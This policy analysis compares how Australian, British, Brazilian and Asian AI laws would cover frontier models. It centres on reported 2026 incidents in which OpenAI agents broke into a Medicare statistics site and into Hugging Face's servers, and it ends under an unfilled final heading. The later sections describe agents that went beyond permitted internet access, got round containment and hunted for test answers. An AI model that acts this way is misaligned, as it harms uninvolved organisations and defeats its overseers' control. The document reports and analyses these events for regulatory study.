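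On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator and mandatory duties for frontier AI companies, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), on a site that tracks AI incidents, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

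- maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- rapidly notify the government of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The duty to maintain security controls would begin earlier than the main duties in South Korea and Vietnam. It would cover all stages of development, so it would apply even to a model that only the lab's own staff can use.

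It is less clear who would do the independent evaluations. Officials named the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White calls them third-party evaluations in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, a term that could also include private testing firms. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set clear capability requirements for whoever tests the models and investigates incidents. This is reasonable because an evaluator who can't make a model show its full abilities may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

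The duties will be part of a wider set of rules. In July, Prime Minister Albanese and two of his ministers, Ayres and Charlton, promised "Australian Standards for AI" in a media release, *AI in Australia's interests*. Capital Brief reported at the time that mandatory standards would reach Parliament in 2027.

### What Australia has decided and what it will only consider

On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. But several recommend only that the government "consider" or "explore" something, so accepting them commits it to very little. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty.

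The six duties include rapid notification of incidents, which the government has announced as policy. Recommendation 3 is for the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would also cover "misaligned behaviour", meaning behavior the developer did not intend. A lab that caught a model trying to disable its own monitoring in a test might not have to report it under the announced duty, but would have to if the government adopted the wider version.

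| Measure | Position after November 10 |
|---|---|
| AI safety regulator with significant penalties | Announced; needs legislation |
| Six duties for frontier AI companies | Announced; needs legislation and exact wording |
| Reporting of misaligned behavior, with deadlines | To be considered |
| Legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses | Options to be explored |
| Criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules | To be considered |
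| Offense of failing to prevent harm by a model | To be considered |

News reports differ on how firmly the government has committed to the six duties. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the government "would consider" them, while Xinhua reports that the new standards will require them. Xinhua's account is probably closer overall, since Albanese promised mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them, but the details could still change.

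Most of the other recommendations concern the government itself, including training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defenses and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. The reviewers also recommended that agencies responsible for national crisis plans report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans. The government has not published the review's findings, so the public can't see why the reviewers recommended only considering some measures rather than adopting them.

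### The possible "failure to prevent" offense

Recommendation 8 is that the Attorney-General's Department consider a new criminal offense. According to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny, the offense would apply to a company "responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct" if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

This wording would cover more companies than the six duties do because it isn't limited to frontier models. Suppose a startup publishes a small open-weight model, and an agent built on it deletes a clinic's patient records. The startup developed the model, so it could be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent such harm. The software company that built the agent and connected it to the clinic's computers might not be guilty, unless adapting a model counts as developing one.

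The wording is also unclear about when a model "engages in" harmful conduct. An agent that breaks into a computer on its own seems to fit. If a criminal uses ransomware that a chatbot wrote on request, a court might decide that the criminal, rather than the model, engaged in the harmful conduct.

Australia already makes it an offense for a company to fail to prevent foreign bribery, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures. If lawmakers created a similar offense for AI, developers would have a strong reason to keep records of their tests and safeguards. They would also need guidance on what is reasonable, since a startup can't afford the testing that a frontier lab can.

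The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, argues that nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The suggested offense only partly meets his demand because it applies to the company, which a court can't imprison. The same recommendation also suggests criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. These could come closer to what Walsh wants if lawmakers applied them to executives.

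The offense could also discourage reporting, because a lab that tells the government about a near miss may be giving prosecutors evidence that it knew its model was dangerous. Recommendation 4 offers a partial solution in the form of protections similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use information that a company shares about a cyber incident. The government would have to design the offense and these protections together.

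### Who is a "frontier AI company"?

The Australian government has not published a legal definition of frontier AI. It describes frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Its separate policy advisory for government agencies, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, describes frontier AI as "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available".

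Both descriptions clearly cover OpenAI but not a supermarket whose shopping assistant is built on someone else's model. Companies in between, such as Moonshot AI, can't be sure whether they are covered. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is very large for an open model but probably falls well short of South Korea's compute threshold. Whether it is among the most advanced models depends on how many models the government counts and how it ranks them.

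Another problem is that the word "available" in the advisory, read literally, excludes unreleased models, although the planned duties would apply throughout development. The advisory did not need precise legal wording because it is about protecting government systems, but a bill that copied this phrase would not cover models that labs use only internally.

An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed conditions for companies that train AI models in the country. In October it advised letting companies train new models there only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also wanted independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. Its final report in November again supported conditions on companies that train advanced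 models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

A condition on training in Australia is easy to enforce because a company that trains there needs Australian data centers. But a lab could avoid the condition by training in Texas and selling the model to Australians. The final report has more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

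### What the Australian bill must settle

The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to a Reuters report cited by Bot Mutiny, but has not set a date. It has promised more work and consultation first. The bill, or regulations under it, will have to settle at least these points:

1. **The threshold.** The government could use training compute, test results, revenue, a list of named companies or some combination. It must also decide whether a company stays covered once its models fall behind the frontier.
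2. **The connection to Australia.** "Operating in Australia" should cover a lab with an office or paying customers there. It may not cover a lab with neither, even if one of its agents reaches an Australian website.
3. **Modified models.** If an Australian company fine-tunes a foreign open-weight model, the bill must make clear whether the original developer, the Australian company or both have the duties.
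4. **Incidents.** The bill needs a definition of an incident, a deadline, and a rule for when the time starts. "Rapidly" could mean 24 hours, as in South Korea's draft notice, or several days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting.
5. **Evaluation.** Companies need to know whether evaluators will test models before release, how much access they will get, and whether Australia will accept tests done in other countries.
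6. **Enforcement.** The government has not given the size of the penalties. It also has not announced whether the regulator could order a company to stop training a model or withdraw it from the market.

### The mandatory guardrails Australia dropped

Australia had considered a very different law two years earlier. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science (2024), opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails would have covered sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, as well as highly capable general-purpose models whose uses nobody could fully foresee.

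The Australian Government abandoned that approach in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relies on existing laws and regulators. The plan's *Keep Australians safe* page assigns the AI Safety Institute to advise ministers and those regulators.

The 2026 plan brings back mandatory rules but applies them to far fewer companies. For example, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants would probably have had duties under the 2024 proposal. Under the 2026 plan, it would have none unless it also developed frontier models, although discrimination and privacy law would still apply. Both proposals cover the most capable general-purpose models, so either could well have applied to a frontier lab.

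### The United Kingdom

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the new government said in the King's Speech that July that it would seek suitable legislation for those working on such models. The manifesto's phrase is still the best guide to whom the promised frontier AI bill would cover. It refers to companies that develop models, so it would include OpenAI and Google DeepMind but exclude hospitals and banks that use their models. "Handful" suggests perhaps five or ten companies, but the phrase doesn't define a cutoff.

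More than two years later, the UK government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, Breese (2026) reported on October 8 in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Four days later, the Cabinet Office announced a group of measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

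The UK government is also seeking new powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services from hackers. In mid-October it proposed adding a clause that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Smith writes that the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

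Under a discretionary power, unlike a threshold, a lab can't calculate whether the government will inspect it and wouldn't know until officials contacted it. But officials could act on a dangerous small model without showing that it had passed 10^26 operations. The power may be hard to use abroad. The government can put pressure on an American lab with an office in London and many British customers, but it would struggle to inspect a Chinese developer that only publishes its models online.

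On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is not a regulator. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it isn't guaranteed to see a model before release or hear about an incident.

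The committee lists ten gaps in British rules. Australia's plan would fill about half of them if Britain copied it.

| Gap in the United Kingdom | What Australia has announced |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harms and acceptable risks | Nothing yet |
| Legal power to get access to models | Companies must allow evaluation |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Independent evaluation |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Security controls at every stage |
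| Evidence of safety before release | Unclear, since evaluation might come later |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Rapid notification |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Penalties, but no stated power to halt |
| Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing specific |
| Liability and compensation | A criminal offense under consideration |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protections for disclosures under consideration |

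Releases of open-weight models are the hardest to reverse, because a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Penalties after release do little in that case, so a government that wants to control such releases needs to check the model beforehand.

The committee also suggests a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Like the offense Australia is considering, a duty on all "AI developers" would apply to makers of small models as well as frontier labs. The committee thinks Britain may need this duty alongside digital rights, targeted rules for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

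These are recommendations to the government, which normally responds to a committee report within two months. No British AI law currently requires a company that trains a frontier model in London to report an incident or submit the model for testing.

### Brazil

Brazil's Senate passed a detailed AI bill, 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill was still not law in early December 2026, and the Chamber can change its definitions. The Senate's version bans some uses of AI, puts heavier duties on a list of high-risk uses, and sets separate duties for general-purpose systems.

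Under that version, a system is general-purpose if it is based on a model that was trained on large-scale databases and can do a wide variety of tasks, including some its developers didn't specifically train it for. This definition covers nearly every large language model. It probably also covers the gardening chatbot from the Chinese example, since that chatbot can also write a poem or summarize a letter.

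The bill would place heavier duties on general-purpose systems that pose "systemic risk", which it defines as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system that significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights. The developer of such a system would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before putting it on the market.

The definition has no compute threshold like the EU's, so a developer would have to judge the model's effect on people's rights. A small but popular chatbot that misleads millions of voters could qualify. A coding agent with few users but an exceptional ability to break into networks is a harder case. Its developer could argue that it endangers computers and not fundamental rights, though that argument would be weak if the agent could shut down a hospital.

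The duty applies before a system goes on the market, so a lab that kept a model for its own staff would probably not have to do the assessment.

### Canada and India

Canada appears to have no current proposal that defines which AI models would have safety duties, because its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

India has chosen voluntary guidance for AI safety. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, rely mainly on existing laws and don't define a class of frontier models with binding duties.

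India has a binding rule on AI-generated content. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on synthetic audio, images and video that could pass for a real person or event. Because the rule applies based on content, it covers a face-swapping app built on a tiny model but not a frontier model that only writes text or code. It would not require a company to label, test or report an agent that can attack computer networks.

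## Comparing the results for six example systems

South Korea, China, Japan and Vietnam have laws in force, so a company can check a particular product against them today. Six examples show how much the results differ:

1. **Closed frontier model.** An American lab trained it with more than 10^26 operations and sells access worldwide through an API for developers.
2. **Open-weight model.** A Chinese lab trained a strong model with about 3 × 10^24 operations and lets anyone download it, but runs no service of its own.
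3. **Distilled model.** A company trains a small model on a frontier model's output and offers it to the public as a chatbot.
4. **Startup's agent.** A startup connects another firm's frontier model to files, a browser and a command line, and sells the result under its own name to anyone who signs up. It doesn't change the model.
5. **Hiring tool.** A vendor sells a program with a tiny model that scores job applicants and automatically rejects the low scorers.
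6. **Unreleased model.** A lab trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and only the lab's own staff use it.

For the last four, assume that the company is based in the country whose law applies.

In the table, "covered" means the company has at least one binding, AI-specific duty to assess or control risks, file the system, or deal with incidents. Duties to label AI-generated content don't count, although the International Trade Administration expects transparency to be the most immediate problem for foreign AI companies in South Korea.

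| System | South Korea | China | Japan | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed frontier model | Unclear: are its effects "broad" and "serious"? | Covered | Not covered | Unclear: is selling from abroad an activity "in Vietnam"? |
| 2. Open-weight model | Not covered | Unclear: is publishing a model "providing a service"? | Not covered | Unclear: is a downloadable model an "AI system"? |
| 3. Distilled model | Unclear: does "training-related" computation include the teacher's training? | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
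| 4. Startup's agent | Unclear: do the duties follow the model or the "AI system"? | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 5. Hiring tool | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 6. Unreleased model | Unclear: does internal use count as "providing" AI? | Unclear: is it a "highly autonomous" decision system? | Not covered | Covered |

The result for Japan is the same for all six systems because Japan only requires companies to cooperate with the government. The AI Business Guidelines apply to all six companies but aren't binding. The bill Japan is preparing would probably change only the first row, since it concerns highly capable AI services with users in Japan.

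In Vietnam, the covered systems carry only light duties because none of the six is on the Prime Minister's high-risk list. The companies mainly have to keep their systems safe and respond to serious incidents. The chatbot's provider may also have to notify the ministry if users could mistake the chatbot for a person.

### The closed frontier model

In South Korea, the doubt is about the model's effects, not its compute. Jie reported in January 2026 that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the safety duties. Yet Epoch AI's central estimates put Grok 3 and Grok 4, which were already on sale, above 10^26 operations. Either officials didn't accept outside estimates, or they thought these models didn't meet one of the other two conditions.

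The January statement came before the flagship models of 2026, so officials may have changed their minds. A lab selling a new flagship model in South Korea would be wise to assume that the model is covered. The labs haven't published compute figures for these models, so there is no confirmed real example of a covered model.

In China, the result depends on the fact that mainland developers can sign up for the API. Sabio, in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, writes that a foreign lab would then need, among other things, a suitable Chinese company to make the application and detailed records of its overseas training data. The regulator may also test the product directly, and a full filing can take several months. A lab that blocks mainland customers avoids all these obstacles. The guide's publisher, AppInChina, sells help with filing, which gives it a reason to interpret the duty broadly, but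 the obstacles are plausible.

In Vietnam, whether the lab is covered depends on where its activity takes place. It would clearly be covered if it opened an office in Hanoi to sell the API.

### The open-weight model

DeepSeek-V3.1 is a well-documented example, though no longer new. Even the top of the 90% range for its training compute is about a ninth of South Korea's threshold, so it doesn't carry safety duties there, however capable it is.

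In China, the lab's duty is unclear because it publishes a model but doesn't run it. According to Sabio, a company that deploys an open-source model itself needs a full filing. This makes the host responsible, but the publisher may have a duty too. The question doesn't arise for DeepSeek because it also runs public services, which appear in Sabio's list of filed services.

Under Vietnam's definition, an AI system takes in data and generates outputs. Model weights posted on a website do neither until someone runs them, so they may not count as an AI system. Even if they do, it is unclear whether a lab is active in Vietnam just because people there can download its weights.

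### The distilled model

In South Korea, whether the student model in the earlier example carries safety duties could depend on computing that the company didn't do. The model passes the threshold only if its total includes the teacher's training, which the ministry's draft notice doesn't appear to mention.

The small model is probably not covered. Even if the ministry counted the teacher model's training, the small model would still have to be state-of-the-art and pose a risk of broad, serious harm.

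The case is much simpler in China, where the company should file the chatbot because it trained the model and offers it to the public. In Vietnam, the company is the provider because it launched the chatbot under its own name.

### The startup's agent

In South Korea, the ministry's August draft would leave the safety duties with the lab, but the Act's term "AI system" could also describe the startup's agent.

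The ministry's January guidelines address which systems are covered and who is responsible for them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026). They can help the startup prepare, but they aren't binding.

A startup that sells to government could also face requirements through its customers. In July, Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers proposed requiring public bodies that use AI to review its security beforehand, control its access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data. 안 reported in August that the bill was before the Assembly.

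In China, the startup is covered whichever model it uses, but the procedure depends on the model. Sabio expects registration will usually be possible if the startup uses a filed model and only writes instructions for it or lets it look up documents. Changing the weights, merging two models or substantially changing the safety layer is much more likely to require a full filing.

If the agent uses the American lab's model from the first example and the lab hasn't filed it, the startup would need the lab's help with a full filing. Switching to a filed Chinese model would probably be easier.

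In Vietnam, the startup is the provider because it sells the agent under its own name. Under the law, startups can get free sample documents, self-assessment tools, training and advice, according to LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025).

### The hiring tool

The tool is covered in South Korea because it rejects people without human review. According to Jie, the government said in January that no service in the country was high-impact yet, so it may not have known of any employer using such a tool.

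The ministry's guideline on high-impact duties gives a small vendor some help with the paperwork. It includes a form for recording safety measures, a checklist and a worked example for hiring.

China's filing rules don't cover the tool because it produces a score, not content for the public. The rules could apply if the vendor added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. Vietnam's high-risk list omits hiring, so only the light duties apply to the tool there.

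### The unreleased model

In South Korea, whether a lab has duties for a model it does not release depends on the meaning of "provide". The same is true for a bank that screens borrowers with its own AI. A lab that sells other models is already an operator, so the question is whether its duties extend to the unreleased model.

In China, the lab doesn't have to file the model, but its ethics committee would have to decide whether the model counts as a highly autonomous decision system, as in the earlier example of the Beijing lab.

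The answer is clearest in Vietnam because its law covers research, development and use as well as products for customers. The lab both develops the model and uses it in its own work, so it must act if a serious incident occurs. It probably doesn't have to place the model in a risk tier yet.

### Capability and coverage

South Korea's law is clear about only two of the six systems. It covers the hiring tool, which has the weakest model, and leaves out the strong open-weight model. Covering the hiring tool makes sense because an unfair rejection can deprive someone of a job. But there is no similar reason to leave out the open-weight model, which could be far more useful to a criminal.

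Of the six systems, the closed frontier model is probably the most capable one on sale, but only China's rules clearly cover it. China's filing tests don't measure hacking ability, so a lab could complete the only procedure that clearly applies to its model without testing one of the model's most dangerous abilities.

China's rules also cover some systems that pose little danger, such as the small distilled chatbot, which needs the same kind of assessment as the frontier model. That requirement is easier to justify if the aim is to control what the public reads than if it is to prevent serious accidents.

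### Duties on the company that builds the application

China and Vietnam place duties on the startup that sells the agent. This makes sense for risks that the startup controls. The startup decides whether the agent can delete files or use a customer's passwords, and it can require human approval for certain actions. The lab that trained the model may not know about these choices.

The startup can't inspect the model's training or correct a fault in its parameters. If the lab is abroad, Vietnam's law clearly covers the startup but may not cover the lab. The startup would then have to respond to an incident that only the lab could fully explain. It could reduce this risk with a contract that requires the lab to help with investigations, though a large lab may not agree to this for a small customer.

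South Korea's draft notice would have the opposite problem, because the lab would have to assess its model without necessarily knowing what each startup had connected it to. A thorough assessment would still be useful, but it might miss the danger that one customer had created by giving the agent control of a payment system.

### Open-weight models without a local provider

Suppose a factory downloads the open-weight model and runs it on its own computers for its engineers. The original lab has no office, customers or service in the country.

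In South Korea, neither company has a safety duty, because the model is below the compute threshold and the engineers don't use it in a high-impact field. China's filing rules exclude the factory because it doesn't offer the model to the public, and Japan's law sets no safety duty for either company.

Vietnam's law does cover the factory, as a deployer. If a serious incident occurs, the factory must record it, notify the authorities and help with the response. In LuatVietnam's translation, "users" have the same duty, and the definition of a user isn't limited to businesses, so someone who runs the model at home could also be covered.

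If ten companies in China host the same model for the public, each should file its own service. All ten might then test nearly the same model, although their filters may differ. A shared assessment of the original model would avoid some of the repeated testing, but each company would still need to test its own filters.

### Systems covered in only one country

No system in the table is clearly covered in more than two of the four countries, and the open-weight model isn't clearly covered in any. The closed frontier model is clearly covered only in China, and the unreleased model only in Vietnam.

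Vietnam's light duties also make the overlap look larger than it is. Without them, the distilled chatbot and the agent would be clearly covered only in China, and the hiring tool only in South Korea. A company that sells in all four countries therefore can't predict whether a system is covered in one country from whether it is covered in another. It needs to repeat the check when a product changes. For example, if an employer let the startup's agent reject job applicants by itself, that use would be high-impact in South Korea even though the model was the same.

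Eight of the 24 results are unclear, four of them in South Korea. The science ministry could settle two of those four in its final notice by stating whether a teacher model's training counts and whether a company that only connects a model to tools has safety duties. Until then, companies can follow the lawyer Kang Ji-won's advice from the November seminar, as reported by ZDNet Korea, to manage the risks even where the law is unclear and to start when they plan and develop a product rather than waiting for a legal review just before launch.

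## Testing the laws against the OpenAI agent intrusions of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into an Australian government website and later into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Both intrusions were cases of autonomous exploitation, meaning that the agents found and used security weaknesses without anyone at OpenAI telling them to attack those systems.

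The intrusions are a hard test for national AI laws because OpenAI was running the agents in-house, mainly on unreleased models, and the organizations whose systems they entered had no part in the work.

### What the agents reached

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that on June 18 (June 19 in Australia) the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

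OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or login credentials, or had deleted anything. Bot Mutiny reports that Prime Minister Albanese later called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy but warned that a similar one elsewhere could have more serious consequences.

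*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian health department were also affected. OpenAI decided that the agent's activity on the Institute's site didn't meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company later gave notice of a sixth government site.

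The Hugging Face intrusion was much larger. It happened during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software weaknesses, and the agents were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI's (2026) update to its first announcement adds that the agents used four accounts on four other online services.

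The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI both describe the research model as the main driver. OpenAI called only the research model "pre-release", so GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already on the market, although OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards. In Australia, the agent was an internal one that also lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

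Anthropic has had the same problem. In July, it revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organizations, according to Smalley and Greig. Current frontier models are capable of such intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute reported on December 1, 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run.

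### When each party knew

The dates below come from OpenAI, Information Age and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| June 18 | An agent breaks into the Medicare statistics website |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
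| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to that intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare intrusion by this date |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency |
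| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told by this date |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

Hugging Face caught the intruders itself but didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI identified the agents as its own four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion in Australia until OpenAI reviewed billions of old training and test runs in August, almost two months after it happened.

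OpenAI waited another four weeks to tell Services Australia. It wanted to finish its investigation first, and later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI apologized for both the intrusions and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

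The government also lost time. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, so the email went unseen for about 35 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days. A short legal deadline for reporting incidents achieves little if nobody monitors the inbox overnight.

### The same intrusion in South Korea, China, Japan and Vietnam

Suppose that on June 18 the same agent had instead broken into a health ministry's website in South Korea, China, Japan or Vietnam, while running on OpenAI's computers outside that country. All four countries had AI laws in force by then. The table covers five questions about those laws and the rules that Australia now plans.

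| Question | South Korea | China | Japan | Vietnam | Australia (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law regulate OpenAI's internal testing? | Unclear | No | Yes, lightly | Unclear | Yes |
| Does it cover an unreleased model? | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the case meet the threshold? | Probably meets the compute test | No, there is no public service | No threshold | Depends on the harm | Not yet defined |
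| Does damage in the country bring in a foreign lab? | Probably not | No | Not by itself | Unclear | Not by itself |
| What would the lab have to do? | Prevent and respond, if covered | Nothing | Cooperate | Prevent and report, if covered | Prevent and report |

**South Korea.** OpenAI sells services to Koreans, so it is an AI business operator. But it is unclear whether Article 32 covers a model that a lab uses only in-house, because the meaning of "provide" is disputed. On the narrow reading, the duty would never begin for the research model, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

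GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to cover because Article 32 applies throughout the life of a model that an operator provides, which should include internal tests after release. If Sol met the three conditions for high-performance AI, OpenAI would have had to assess the danger of testing it with reduced safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, agents running on Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. Article 32 might therefore have covered that part of the incident, but not most of the break-in, which the research model carried out.

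OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no compute figure for either. Both probably passed 10^26 operations, as the leading American labs' 2026 flagship models very likely did. The Australian intrusions happened during "training and evaluation", so an agent can cause harm before its training is over. A lab could argue that a model still in training had not yet reached the compute threshold, but that argument would rarely work for a large model that had completed pretraining.

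OpenAI would have trouble denying that the other two conditions are met. In July it said the Hugging Face incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and in August it warned that its models could exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems.

OpenAI would have a better argument that the intrusions fall outside the Act's territorial scope. The Act covers AI abroad that affects users or markets in South Korea, and a "user" is someone who receives an AI product or service. Officials whose website an agent breaks into haven't received one. Copying a few files from a statistics site wouldn't affect a market either, though a break-in at a large Korean cloud company might.

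The high-impact rules wouldn't apply, because researching medical spending isn't one of the listed uses in health care. Whether the pending bill on agents applies may also depend on the meaning of "provide".

China's filing rules would not apply, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models to the mainland public. Damage to a Chinese ministry wouldn't change this, because the Interim Measures apply to a foreign company through its users in China, and the ministry would be a victim rather than a user. The ethics review rules wouldn't apply either, because they cover research institutions in China.

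China's Cybersecurity Law fits the intrusions better, although it isn't an AI law. It prohibits any person or organization from illegally entering someone else's network. Since its January 2026 amendments, it also lets the authorities pursue foreign organizations whose activities endanger the country's network security and, in serious cases, freeze their assets. But it punishes damage after the event, and would not have required an American lab to contain its agents beforehand or report the agents' actions to the Chinese authorities.

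**Japan.** The AI Promotion Act covers OpenAI because it develops AI and does business in Japan, whether or not a particular model is released. But OpenAI's only duty would be to cooperate with the government.

Officials could analyze the case under Article 16 if someone's inappropriate use of AI had infringed people's rights. Testing an agent without adequate barriers could well count as inappropriate use. It is less clear whose rights an agent infringes by reading a ministry's program files. Officials could still ask OpenAI for its logs, but the Act has no penalty for refusing.

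The bigger problem is that the Act would not have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. Officials can't analyze a case they don't know about, and the ministry's own staff might have missed it, as Australia's did. The bill Japan is preparing would deal with unexpected behavior by AI, but it concerns services with users in Japan, so it might cover GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model.

Vietnam's law would have covered the test if OpenAI had run it in Hanoi, just as it covers the unreleased model in the earlier comparison.

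Whether Vietnam's law covers a test run in the United States depends on what counts as an AI activity "in Vietnam". The science ministry could argue that part of the activity took place there, because the agent read and created files on a Vietnamese server. OpenAI could reply that it was doing research in America and had no Vietnamese project. The ministry's argument is reasonable, but the law was probably written for companies that choose to do business in Vietnam, so OpenAI's reading may be more likely to prevail.

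The harm might also be too small to count as a serious incident. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could qualify as a serious infringement of an organization's rights. The Medicare intrusion, which exposed no personal data, might meet the law's definition, which includes near misses, but not the decree's narrower one.

### Would Australia's plan have covered it?

A journalist asked Albanese on November 10 whether the June incident would have breached the new laws had they been in force. He did not answer directly, according to the Guardian's report cited by Bot Mutiny. A precise answer may not have been possible because the government has not published a bill, but the announced duties suggest a probable one.

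OpenAI is a frontier AI company by any sensible definition, it does business in Australia, and the planned security controls would cover its internal agents. On these points, Australia's plan would fit the June case better than any of the four laws in force.

Whether OpenAI broke the rules would then depend on what controls the rules required. According to Smalley and Greig, the company now blocks live internet access in the affected research environments and gives its agents stored copies of web pages. It also said its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. These statements suggest that fairly ordinary precautions could have prevented or stopped the intrusion. A regulator could use them as evidence that OpenAI's earlier controls were inadequate, though OpenAI might answer that nobody had seen an agent do this before June.

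The Hugging Face case is harder because OpenAI had not given those agents direct access to the internet, and they got around the controls. A duty to "maintain" security controls could require that the controls work, or only that a company make a reasonable effort. OpenAI would be in breach on the first reading but might not be on the second. An internal team had already seen agents reach the internet in late May, so OpenAI would find it harder to show that its effort was reasonable.

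The reporting duty also depends on what counts as an incident. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the planned notification duty as covering "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions. The review only recommended considering such a duty. A break-in at a government website would probably be reportable even under a narrow definition of an incident.

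Xinhua reports that the plan's standards would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia, so OpenAI would be covered because of its business in the country, not because of the damage there.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed

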